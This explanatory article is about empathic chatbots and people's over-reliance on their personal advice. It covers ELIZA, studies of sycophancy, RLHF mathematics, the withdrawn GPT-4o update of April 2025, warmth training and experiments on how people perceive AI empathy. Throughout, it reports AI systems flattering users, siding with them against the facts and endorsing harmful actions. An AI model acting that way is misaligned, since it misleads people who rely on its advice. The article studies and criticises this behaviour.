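# Empathic AI Systems and Over-Reliance on Their Advice

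## Empathic chatbots, advice and over-reliance

An empathic AI system is a chatbot whose replies express concern for the user and understanding of their feelings, whether or not the system feels anything. This includes products sold as companions and general assistants such as ChatGPT, which also answer a message about a bad day with sympathy. People ask these systems questions about their own lives, and critics worry that users give the answers too much weight. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first program of this kind, raised the same worry in *ELIZA* (1966), his paper on the program.

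For example, a woman might tell a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother. He came two hours late to their mother's birthday dinner, she told him in front of the guests that he need not have come, and he left. She asks who was right. The chatbot answers that her anger makes sense after weeks of planning, that his lateness was disrespectful and that she was entitled to say so. She had been thinking of ringing him to apologise, but now she decides to wait for his call.

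The remark that her anger makes sense is expressed empathy, which is wording that conveys understanding and care, as distinct from feeling them. The verdict on the brother is counsel, advice on what a person should do or think about their own life, where often nobody can check the answer. She relies on the chatbot by waiting for the call, since reliance means acting on what an adviser says or adopting it as one's own view. Over-reliance is relying on advice more than its quality warrants, for example by accepting it when it is wrong, so whether she over-relies depends on how good the advice was. It was poor if her brother was late because he had been sitting with a sick friend, but it may have been fair if he does this every year. The chatbot had only her account, and language models also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts warrant.

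### Counting wrong advice

When questions have known answers, experimenters can measure over-reliance by giving participants a mix of correct and deliberately wrong suggestions and calculating the share of wrong ones they accept. How often participants follow advice overall is a poor measure of over-reliance because it also counts the good advice they accept. Suppose an adviser makes 20 suggestions, 5 of them wrong. One participant accepts all 15 good suggestions and none of the wrong ones, while another accepts 11 good ones and 4 wrong ones. Both follow the advice 75% of the time, but the first has an over-reliance rate of zero and the second a rate of 80%.

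In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 participants discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. After the last conversation, they did a task about alternative uses for a household item, in which some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible uses. An impossible use is objectively wrong, so accepting one counts as over-reliance. The researchers had no such standard for the relationship advice, and they asked about attitudes, such as how close participants felt to the AI and how willing they were to take personal questions to it. The household task can stand in for the advice only if people who are careless about one are also careless about the other. This is an assumption, since someone might accept an impossible use for a household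 item and still think carefully before leaving a partner.

The birthday quarrel has no verifiable right answer. Some of the relevant facts are missing, reasonable people differ on how to weigh lateness against a public scolding, and nobody can observe what would have happened if she had rung her brother that evening.

Researchers use proxies instead. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports a randomised trial that asked 2,302 UK residents, two to three weeks after a single conversation, whether they had followed the advice. Their answers measure reliance only as they remember and report it. To judge the quality of the advice, the team had clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors grade sample replies, then trained a model on the grades. The model distinguished clearly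 safe replies from clearly harmful ones with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 70% when it had to place replies on a five-step scale of harm. Such a grader can catch dangerous advice, but it would probably pass the reply about the brother, which endangers no one, though it may still be unfair.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, the program that first raised these questions, gave no advice. It ran on a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The user typed a sentence on a typewriter and the machine typed one back. It built its replies from a script, a set of keywords with rules for transforming the sentences that contained them. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords. His best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking.

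One exchange from the sample conversation in Weizenbaum's paper is enough to follow the procedure. The user types "You don't argue with me."

1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word. "You" is a keyword.
2. During the same pass it swaps the pronouns. "You" becomes "I" and "me" becomes "you", which leaves "I don't argue with you".
3. It tries the patterns that belong to the keyword, in order. The first requires the words "I remind you of" and fails. The second requires "I are" and fails too. The third, (0 I 0 YOU), fits any sentence that ends in "you" and has an "I" somewhere before it, because each 0 stands for any number of words, including none.
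4. The match cuts the sentence into four pieces: nothing, "I", "don't argue with", and "you".
5. The pattern comes with a template, WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU, in which the 3 marks the place of the third piece. The machine prints WHY DO YOU THINK I DON'T ARGUE WITH YOU.

The next time the same pattern matches, the program uses the next template in its list to avoid repeating itself. When it finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user mentioned earlier.

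The program produced expressions of sympathy the same way. In the script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper, a user who reports being sad, unhappy, depressed or sick can trigger the template "I am sorry to hear you are", which the program completes with the user's own word. The words happy, elated, glad and better lead to "How have I helped you to be", implying that the program caused the improvement. This is a minimal form of expressed empathy, and readers can inspect every step of it.

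Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because a program in that role can know almost nothing about the world and still seem to follow the conversation. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it helps the speaker to keep "his sense of being heard and understood".

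### How users responded

Weizenbaum had trouble convincing some users that no human was typing the replies. Others knew this, including his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time before she asked to try it. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) reports that she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes a similar scene at Stanford, where a computer scientist named Yershov told the Doctor program his worries about his wife and children while colleagues watched. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, even some practising psychotherapists believed that the program could automate talk therapy.

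These are anecdotes, and the conditions favoured the illusion. Before a first session, users were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and never to leave that role. When they did leave it, the replies quickly got worse. The famous sample conversation was also edited before publication. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, compares it with a 1965 version from the MIT archives that has different wording and does not mention the user's mother. Weizenbaum also did not report how many people confided in the program, or whether anyone lived differently afterwards. Still, Yershov and the secretary both confided in it even though they knew it was a program. The tendency to credit a computer with more understanding than it has is now called the "ELIZA effect".

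Weizenbaum warned in 1966 that if a program can so easily create the illusion that it understands, it may also create the illusion that its judgement deserves belief. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. In the birthday case, the danger is that the sentence about the woman's anger makes the sentence about who was right more believable, although it is no evidence of who was right.

### What Weizenbaum concluded

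Weizenbaum's early doubts about machine therapy were technical. Kenneth Colby, a practising psychoanalyst, wanted to use conversational programs with real patients, and in 1967 Weizenbaum replied that unsolved problems in computing would delay this for a very long time. By the time of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he was arguing instead that, however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

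David Berry, a member of the project reconstructing ELIZA's code, collects the main passages from Weizenbaum in *The Limits of Computation*. Weizenbaum grants that computers can make psychiatric judgements, and that some may even be correct, but holds that they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach their results "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He distinguishes deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which he wants left to people. Part of his reason is that, as he wrote in 1972, nobody is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", so a person who disagrees has no theory to dispute and no one to hold to account.

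Colleagues objected, including the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. In a 1976 review, which akito-fujita (2023) reposted, he complained that Weizenbaum saw no benefit that could justify programs that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Buchanan replied that competent physicians and managers learn a tool's scope and limits before they use it. That is a fair defense of physicians' use, but it applies less well to the woman with the quarrel, who has no training in the tool's limits and whom its warmth may distract from them. Weizenbaum's argument also has a gap, because he asserts that no one should accept the basis on which a machine judges without adequately explaining why to someone a chatbot has helped.

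### From ELIZA to language models

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce a reply piece by piece. Their replies can contain things the user never supplied. The woman might get a guess at how her brother saw the evening, a draft apology, or a question about whether he had given a reason for being late. ELIZA discarded nearly every sentence after answering it. Weizenbaum thought the real test of understanding was whether a listener could draw valid conclusions from what he heard. He imagined a later ELIZA that would build up a picture of its user and notice contradictions, and he expected that conversations with it "would often turn into arguments".

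The advice can also be good, or at least safe. In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the replies from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Without the team's filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The philosopher Shannon Vallor's comparison of AI to a mirror may suggest that a chatbot only reflects its user. That is true of ELIZA by design, and true of a language model to the extent that its answer changes with who tells the story while the facts stay the same. One could test this by having the brother describe the same dinner and checking whether the chatbot now takes his side.

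### How many people ask

In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures that TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported in June. Fewer use them for advice. In the most recent US survey on this, by the *Washington Post* and Elon University, 27% of respondents took personal, emotional or social questions to a chatbot. The share was similar across race, sex and level of education, and half of those who used chatbots this way said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. According to the Korean journalist Kim (김, 2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), YouGov interviewed 4,000 US adults for the survey in May 2026 and selected a representative sample of 1,000 who regularly use AI. If the 27% refers to those regular users, the share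 among all adults is lower.

Other estimates use different questions and different populations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that 12% of US teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Luettgau and colleagues conclude from consumer surveys and usage data available in 2025 that up to 20% of language-model users regularly ask for personal advice. The share of any whole population would be smaller, since not everyone uses language models.

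Commercial surveys produce more striking numbers but deserve less trust. In August 2026, the South Korean recruitment service Catch published a survey of 1,110 Generation Z job-seekers. Kim reports that 70% had confided a worry to generative AI, and 76% of those had acted on its advice at some point. Asked whom they turn to first, 31% named friends, 26% AI, 18% family and 4% a professional counsellor. *One in six Brits have chosen an AI chatbot over a friend* (Ingham, 2026) reported in September that one in six British adults had chosen a chatbot's advice over a friend's, according to research from the greeting-card company thortful. The Catch survey covered only young job-seekers, who do not represent the whole country, and thortful has a commercial interest in friendship.

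People generally don't turn to chatbots for comfort. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 participants to describe a personal situation and rate how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from an AI or from someone close. Participants valued emotional support about three-quarters of a standard deviation more from someone close than from an AI. There was no significant difference between the two for practical information and new perspectives.

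*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, Pew, August 2026) found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, June 2026) reported that young adults are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally.

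## How a chatbot comes to side with the person asking

Developers build a chatbot in two stages, and both make it more likely to agree with the user. The first stage, pretraining on large amounts of text, produces a base model, which continues any text it receives by predicting the next piece. Its output is influenced by the prompt, which usually contains only the user's account. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on sample replies and then rewarding it for replies that score well. This makes agreement even more likely because people tend to rate agreeable replies higher.

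### One side of the story

When the woman from the birthday dinner asks who was right, the model has only her account. It produces text that is likely to follow what she wrote. Her account makes her brother sound thoughtless, so the reply is likely to treat him that way. This can happen even if no one has rewarded the model for flattery.

Experiments on questions with known answers support this account. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of small open models, which are versions saved at different points in training. They gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once alone and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured the probability of each option. These probabilities can reveal shifts too small to change the model's answer. For example, if a model initially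 rates the correct answer, C, three times as likely as B, a user's sentence that doubles the odds of B against C moves the model toward B, but it still answers C. The model would switch to B if the sentence quadrupled those odds.

Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when the user responded to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version changed its answer after this objection more often than its base model did. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to claims in the prompt comes from pretraining, while changing an answer after an objection comes from post-training. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy begins.

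A model might defer to a claim because it treats the claim as information, or because training has taught it to please whoever makes the claim. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate these explanations in four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The same claim had more effect when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source rather than to the user.

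The team also searched open models for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that support sycophancy. Disabling a tiny set of them made the models defer less to users but also accept fewer corrections from reliable sources. Much factual sycophancy therefore looks like the useful ability to accept correction, but with too much trust in the user's word. A chatbot could not advise the woman at all without taking some of her account on trust.

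Neither team tested personal quarrels, so applying their results on quiz questions to the birthday dinner is an inference. The inference is plausible because a model may have learned the answer to a quiz question in pretraining, but it has only her account of the dinner. Still, a friend who heard only her version could ask whether her brother had given a reason, so the lack of his account does not fully explain why a chatbot takes her side.

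### How ratings reward agreement

In a common form of post-training, developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a preference model, which scores replies. The chatbot then generates replies to many prompts, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

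Most preference models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, and it rises towards 100% as A's score increases relative to B's.

Suppose reply A tells the woman that she was entitled to scold her brother, and reply B asks whether he had given a reason for being late. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the formula fits when A's score exceeds B's by the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such a small lead can have a large effect. In their idealised version of the training, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of e^(β × 0.41), where β is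 how hard the training pushes towards high scores and away from the model's earlier behaviour.

If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, then at β = 1 it gives the agreeable reply 60% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. A higher β amplifies the raters' preference, raising the share to 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real training only approximates the formula.

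The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the user beforehand. If it agreed 1% of the time, as it might with someone who thinks the Earth is flat, the same score difference at β = 5 would raise that to only 7%. On a question such as who was right at the dinner, a model may well start closer to 50%. If so, the mathematics implies that the same bias among raters would change personal advice more than it would change answers about settled facts.

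Training amplifies a preference for correction in the same way, so the result depends on which replies score higher. The RLHF paper's team tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When the researchers drew several replies per prompt and kept the best-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, which were the majority.

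Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that this bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They did not test this, but someone who asks about their own quarrel would clearly judge the reply less impartially than a stranger would.

### Early evidence from Anthropic

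Researchers at Anthropic had found signs of this process three years earlier. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it, and less when the user said they disliked it. When a user credited a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants analysed it under that name, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%. When asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

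The team then examined the human ratings behind such systems. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better reply, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these features predicted the human choice correctly 71% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. The raters' preference for agreement was therefore mild, much like the 60 out of 100 in the example above.

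Next, the researchers tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This difference suggests that some of the preference for agreement is a preference for fuller answers. The sycophantic replies were also unusually convincing, because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

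Training on such a model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the team sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score, the replies repeated fewer mistakes and agreed with fewer wrong answers. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues therefore treated human preferences as one cause among several, which fits the later finding that base models already defer to claims in the prompt.

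### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of preference training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The company said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

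OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed explanation. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. An update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

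The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who asked the questions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia later conjectured that this arrangement would produce the most sycophancy. Someone who describes a quarrel and is told they were right has an obvious reason to press thumbs-up, while the other person in the quarrel cannot rate the answer.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Users' approval could not reveal the problem, because people can also like a model that is too eager to please them. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

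OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company thought each change may have contributed, so the episode does not show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered on their own. OpenAI had access to all the data but still missed the problem until after release. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* mentions a more deliberate case. According to Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, developers trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities.

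### Training a model to be warm

Developers also train chatbots to sound friendly and caring, and this can make them agree with users more, even when nobody rates the replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported evidence of this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They collected 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style, with more empathy and validating language, while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten replies.

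The researchers compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals had error rates between 4% and 35% across these tasks. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the largest increase was 8.6 points, on medical questions. The increases given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, are higher than the averages in its results.

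The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the gap was clearly wider when a user sounded sad or stated a false belief. It narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The Oxford Internet Institute gives an example in a summary under the same title (2026). Most models say the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

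To check whether any retraining would have made the models similarly less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The error rates of the cold models ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest, did about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in error rates. Warmth is therefore the likely cause of the additional errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

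One possible explanation is pretraining. People often soften unwelcome truths to spare someone's feelings, so warm language and reluctance to contradict may tend to occur together in human writing. A model that learns to use warmer language may then also become more reluctant to contradict. If so, an empathic AI system's sentence about the woman's anger and its verdict in her favour would partly come from the same training.

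The experiment is limited as evidence about advice because its main tests had verifiable answers, and commercial developers may use more careful methods than retraining on rewritten chats. The team reports early evidence that warm models also affirm users more in personal situations where they should not. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the team instructed the original models to be warm instead of retraining them.

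### How often chatbots affirm the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports several studies, the first of which is the largest measurement of sycophancy in personal advice. The paper focuses on social sycophancy, which is sycophancy towards the user's actions, perspective and self-image. A chatbot can show it even while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

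The team tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. For each set, they calculated the action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirm the user's action, excluding replies where it is unclear whether they do.

| Prompts | Number | Average rate for the models | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about personal matters | 3,027 | 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
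| Statements describing potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% | none |

The preprint of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, lists rates between 77% and 94% for the individual models on the general questions. They average 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39% and more than twice as high. The published summary gives the result as "49% more often than humans", which is easy to misread because a rate 49% higher than 39% would be only 58%.

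The figure of 49 probably combines two such gaps. Stanford's announcement of the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, uses it for the general questions and the Reddit posts together. The gaps for these are 48 and 51 points, which average about 49 when weighted by the number of prompts.

#### What the rate leaves out

Most replies to the general questions did not clearly affirm or reject what the user had done, and the rate ignores them. Human annotators often disagreed about whether such replies were neutral or quietly approving, so the team kept only the clear cases. The counts in the preprint make it possible to put the other replies back in:

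| Source of the reply | Clearly affirms | Clearly does not | Neither | Action endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |

GPT-4o's rate of 91% thus applies to only about a fifth of its replies. As a share of all replies, clear approval was no more common from Mistral-7B than from humans. Clear disapproval differed more consistently, making up 19% of the human replies and 2% to 7% of the replies from each of the 11 models. A user with a bad plan would have been several times less likely to hear a plain objection from any of these chatbots than from the humans.

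Most of the human answers were highly rated Reddit comments, and some came from professional advice columnists. Commenters and columnists write for an audience that may enjoy bluntness, so the human rate of 39% could be lower than the rate among people who advise someone they know.

#### The Reddit posts

The Reddit posts come from a forum called r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The top commenter said visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o found no fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

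Like the models, these commenters had only the poster's version of events. They still found fault with the poster, so a one-sided account does not force an adviser to take the poster's side. The posts are therefore a useful test, but the comparison with humans has several weaknesses.

The human rate is zero because the researchers selected only posts that had received a verdict against the poster, so no model could score below it. Any disagreement with the forum counts as sycophancy, even where the forum was harsh or mistaken. In the preprint, the researchers treated the top comment as the community's verdict, and Reddit users may not share other people's norms. Cheng and colleagues report that the finding holds when paid online workers judge the posts instead, but the norms remain largely American.

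For the main figure, the models also had to answer with only one of two verdicts. A coin toss would clear half of the posters, so the 51% average alone does not show whether the models were biased towards the user or judged poorly. Distinguishing the two would also require knowing how often the models clear posters whom the forum found blameless. When the team let the models answer freely and classified the replies afterwards, the average was 56%. The rate also varied widely between models, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen according to The Decoder, which suggests that one-sided prompts and human ratings do not lead every developer's model to the same result.

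#### Statements about harmful actions

The third set contains single sentences from another Reddit advice forum, in which people mention lying, forging a signature or drinking before they meet someone. This set has no human rate for comparison. The sentences also appear without their context, and many do not ask for approval.

The preprint's rates of clear approval for harmful conduct range from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, with an average of 47%. These rates count only replies that took a clear position, so the average does not mean that the models approved of nearly half of all the harmful actions. Only 8% of GPT-5's replies took a clear position, so its rate of 57% is based on 502 replies out of more than 6,400.

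### Has the rate fallen?

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests from March to August 2025, and GPT-5 was the newest model they tested. Their version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew, and it already had an endorsement rate of 91% on the general questions. Withdrawing the update removed a conspicuous excess, but OpenAI's models had affirmed users at high rates even before the update.

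Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how often models released in 2026 changed their answer to a factual question after the user suggested a different one. Claude Opus 5 did so in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. In half of the cases the model had been wrong and the user's suggestion was correct, so these rates don't measure sycophancy alone.

A low rate of adopting users' suggestions can also be a sign of stubbornness. Opus 5 resisted users better than Sonnet 5, but it also resisted good evidence. When the same suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it in only 27% of cases, against 98% for Sonnet 5.

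None of this can be compared with the 87% from 2025, because a model that holds firm on a chemistry question might still tell the woman that she was right about her brother. Whether newer chatbots side with their users less often in personal matters is therefore still unknown. Answering this directly would require running the same 3,027 questions on the newer models and counting both approvals and objections.

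## What machine-written empathy does for the person reading it

The woman from the birthday dinner received a verdict on her brother and a sentence sympathising with her anger. Psychologists have compared such sentences with sympathy written by humans. Readers usually rate the machine's wording higher, but they rate the same wording lower when they believe a machine wrote it.

### Three kinds of empathy

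Psychologists use the word "empathy" for at least three things. Cognitive empathy means recognising what someone feels, affective empathy means sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy means caring enough to want to help. A woman's friend might notice that she is hurt as well as angry, become angry on her behalf and offer to speak to her brother. A person can have one kind without the others. A swindler, for example, may recognise a widow's loneliness without sharing it or wanting to relieve it.

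A chatbot's wording can demonstrate only cognitive empathy, and only in the sense of describing a feeling correctly. If the reply describes the woman as hurt as well as angry, she can compare this with how she feels. She cannot verify "I feel for you" this way, because a program can print the sentence without feeling anything, as ELIZA did when it told users it was sorry they were sad. A chatbot can also help, for example by drafting a message to the brother, but this does not prove that it cares about her.

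*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team prompted ChatGPT to respond with empathy to their own worries and successes. Its replies expressed sorrow and joy, and also stated that it cannot share feelings as humans do. The team wondered how much such disclaimers matter to readers.

### How readers rate the replies

An early experiment separated the effect of a reply's words from the effect of being told who wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then sent each of them a reply written by either an AI or a person without special training. Each reply was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, sometimes falsely. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did and identified their emotions more accurately, but labelling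 a reply as AI-written made people feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and recipients felt equally heard by the AI and the person.

In a follow-up study, other people rated the replies and found that the AI kept more strictly to emotional support and avoided excessive practical suggestions. The AI may therefore have made people feel heard partly by giving them less advice.

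*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in all. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with a reply from GPT-4 and a reply from a human. Two of the experiments tested whether trained humans would do better than untrained ones. In one of these, the third experiment, the humans were five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. The 247 participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, giving them an average of 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the volunteers' replies.

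Telling participants who wrote each reply reduced the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. Participants who were not told rated the AI 0.83 points higher and preferred its reply 74% of the time. Those who were told rated it 0.38 points higher and preferred its reply 62% of the time.

A fourth experiment tested what made the AI's replies seem compassionate, using 58 participants who all knew who had written each reply. The AI's replies scored higher by 0.24 points on understanding (an effect size of 0.51 standard deviations), 0.30 points on validation (0.59) and 0.55 points on caring (1.02). The difference was largest for caring, although the wording of a reply cannot show whether its writer cares.

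These results do not show that GPT-4 comforts people better than a crisis line does. The participants judged replies to someone else's experience, and the volunteers had trained for telephone calls, not for writing a single message. In a supplementary comparison, the volunteers' replies scored no higher than those of amateurs selected for their compassionate writing, so the task may not have used the volunteers' strengths.

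### What the AI label takes away

Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested whether replies seem more empathic when readers think a human wrote them, by giving everyone AI-generated replies and varying the stated author. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* summarises their nine studies, which had more than 6,000 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. Half believed that another participant had written it, and they rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than the other half did. A random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second roughly 60% of the time.

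The result also holds for a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 participants and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Even participants who knew an AI had replied gave average ratings above 8 out of 10, so the label somewhat weakened a good impression.

The AI label's effect on ratings depended on the kind of empathy. The label made almost no difference when Rubin's team had the AI concentrate on recognising the person's feelings, but it lowered ratings when the reply claimed to share those feelings or to care. Readers therefore accepted that a machine could recognise a feeling, but doubted that it could share one or care about them.

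The label can also affect how far people trust advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated medical advice labelled as coming from AI 0.27 standard deviations lower for empathy and 0.28 lower for reliability than advice labelled as coming from a human. They found both equally easy to understand. A clear label may therefore give some protection against over-reliance, though the effect is small and the study measured people's ratings rather than their decisions.

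### Which source people choose

Most of these experiments assigned people to a source. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose in each situation whether to hear from a human or an AI, and truthfully labelled who or what wrote each reply. The last column of the table gives the AI's lead on a seven-point scale. The first study used a general rating of the reply, and the others measured how far the reply made people feel heard.

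| Participants | Situations | Authors of the human replies | Share of choices for a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Imagined | Research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Imagined | Research assistants | 58% | 0.84 |
| 195 students | Imagined | Selected amateurs and crisis responders | 62% | 0.21 |
| 148 adults | Their own | Online workers | 58% | 0.26 |

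The preference for humans was consistent but modest, and in the first and last studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, where the human replies were better. Half the situations in that study were also happy ones, for which Ovsyannikova and colleagues had found a smaller AI advantage.

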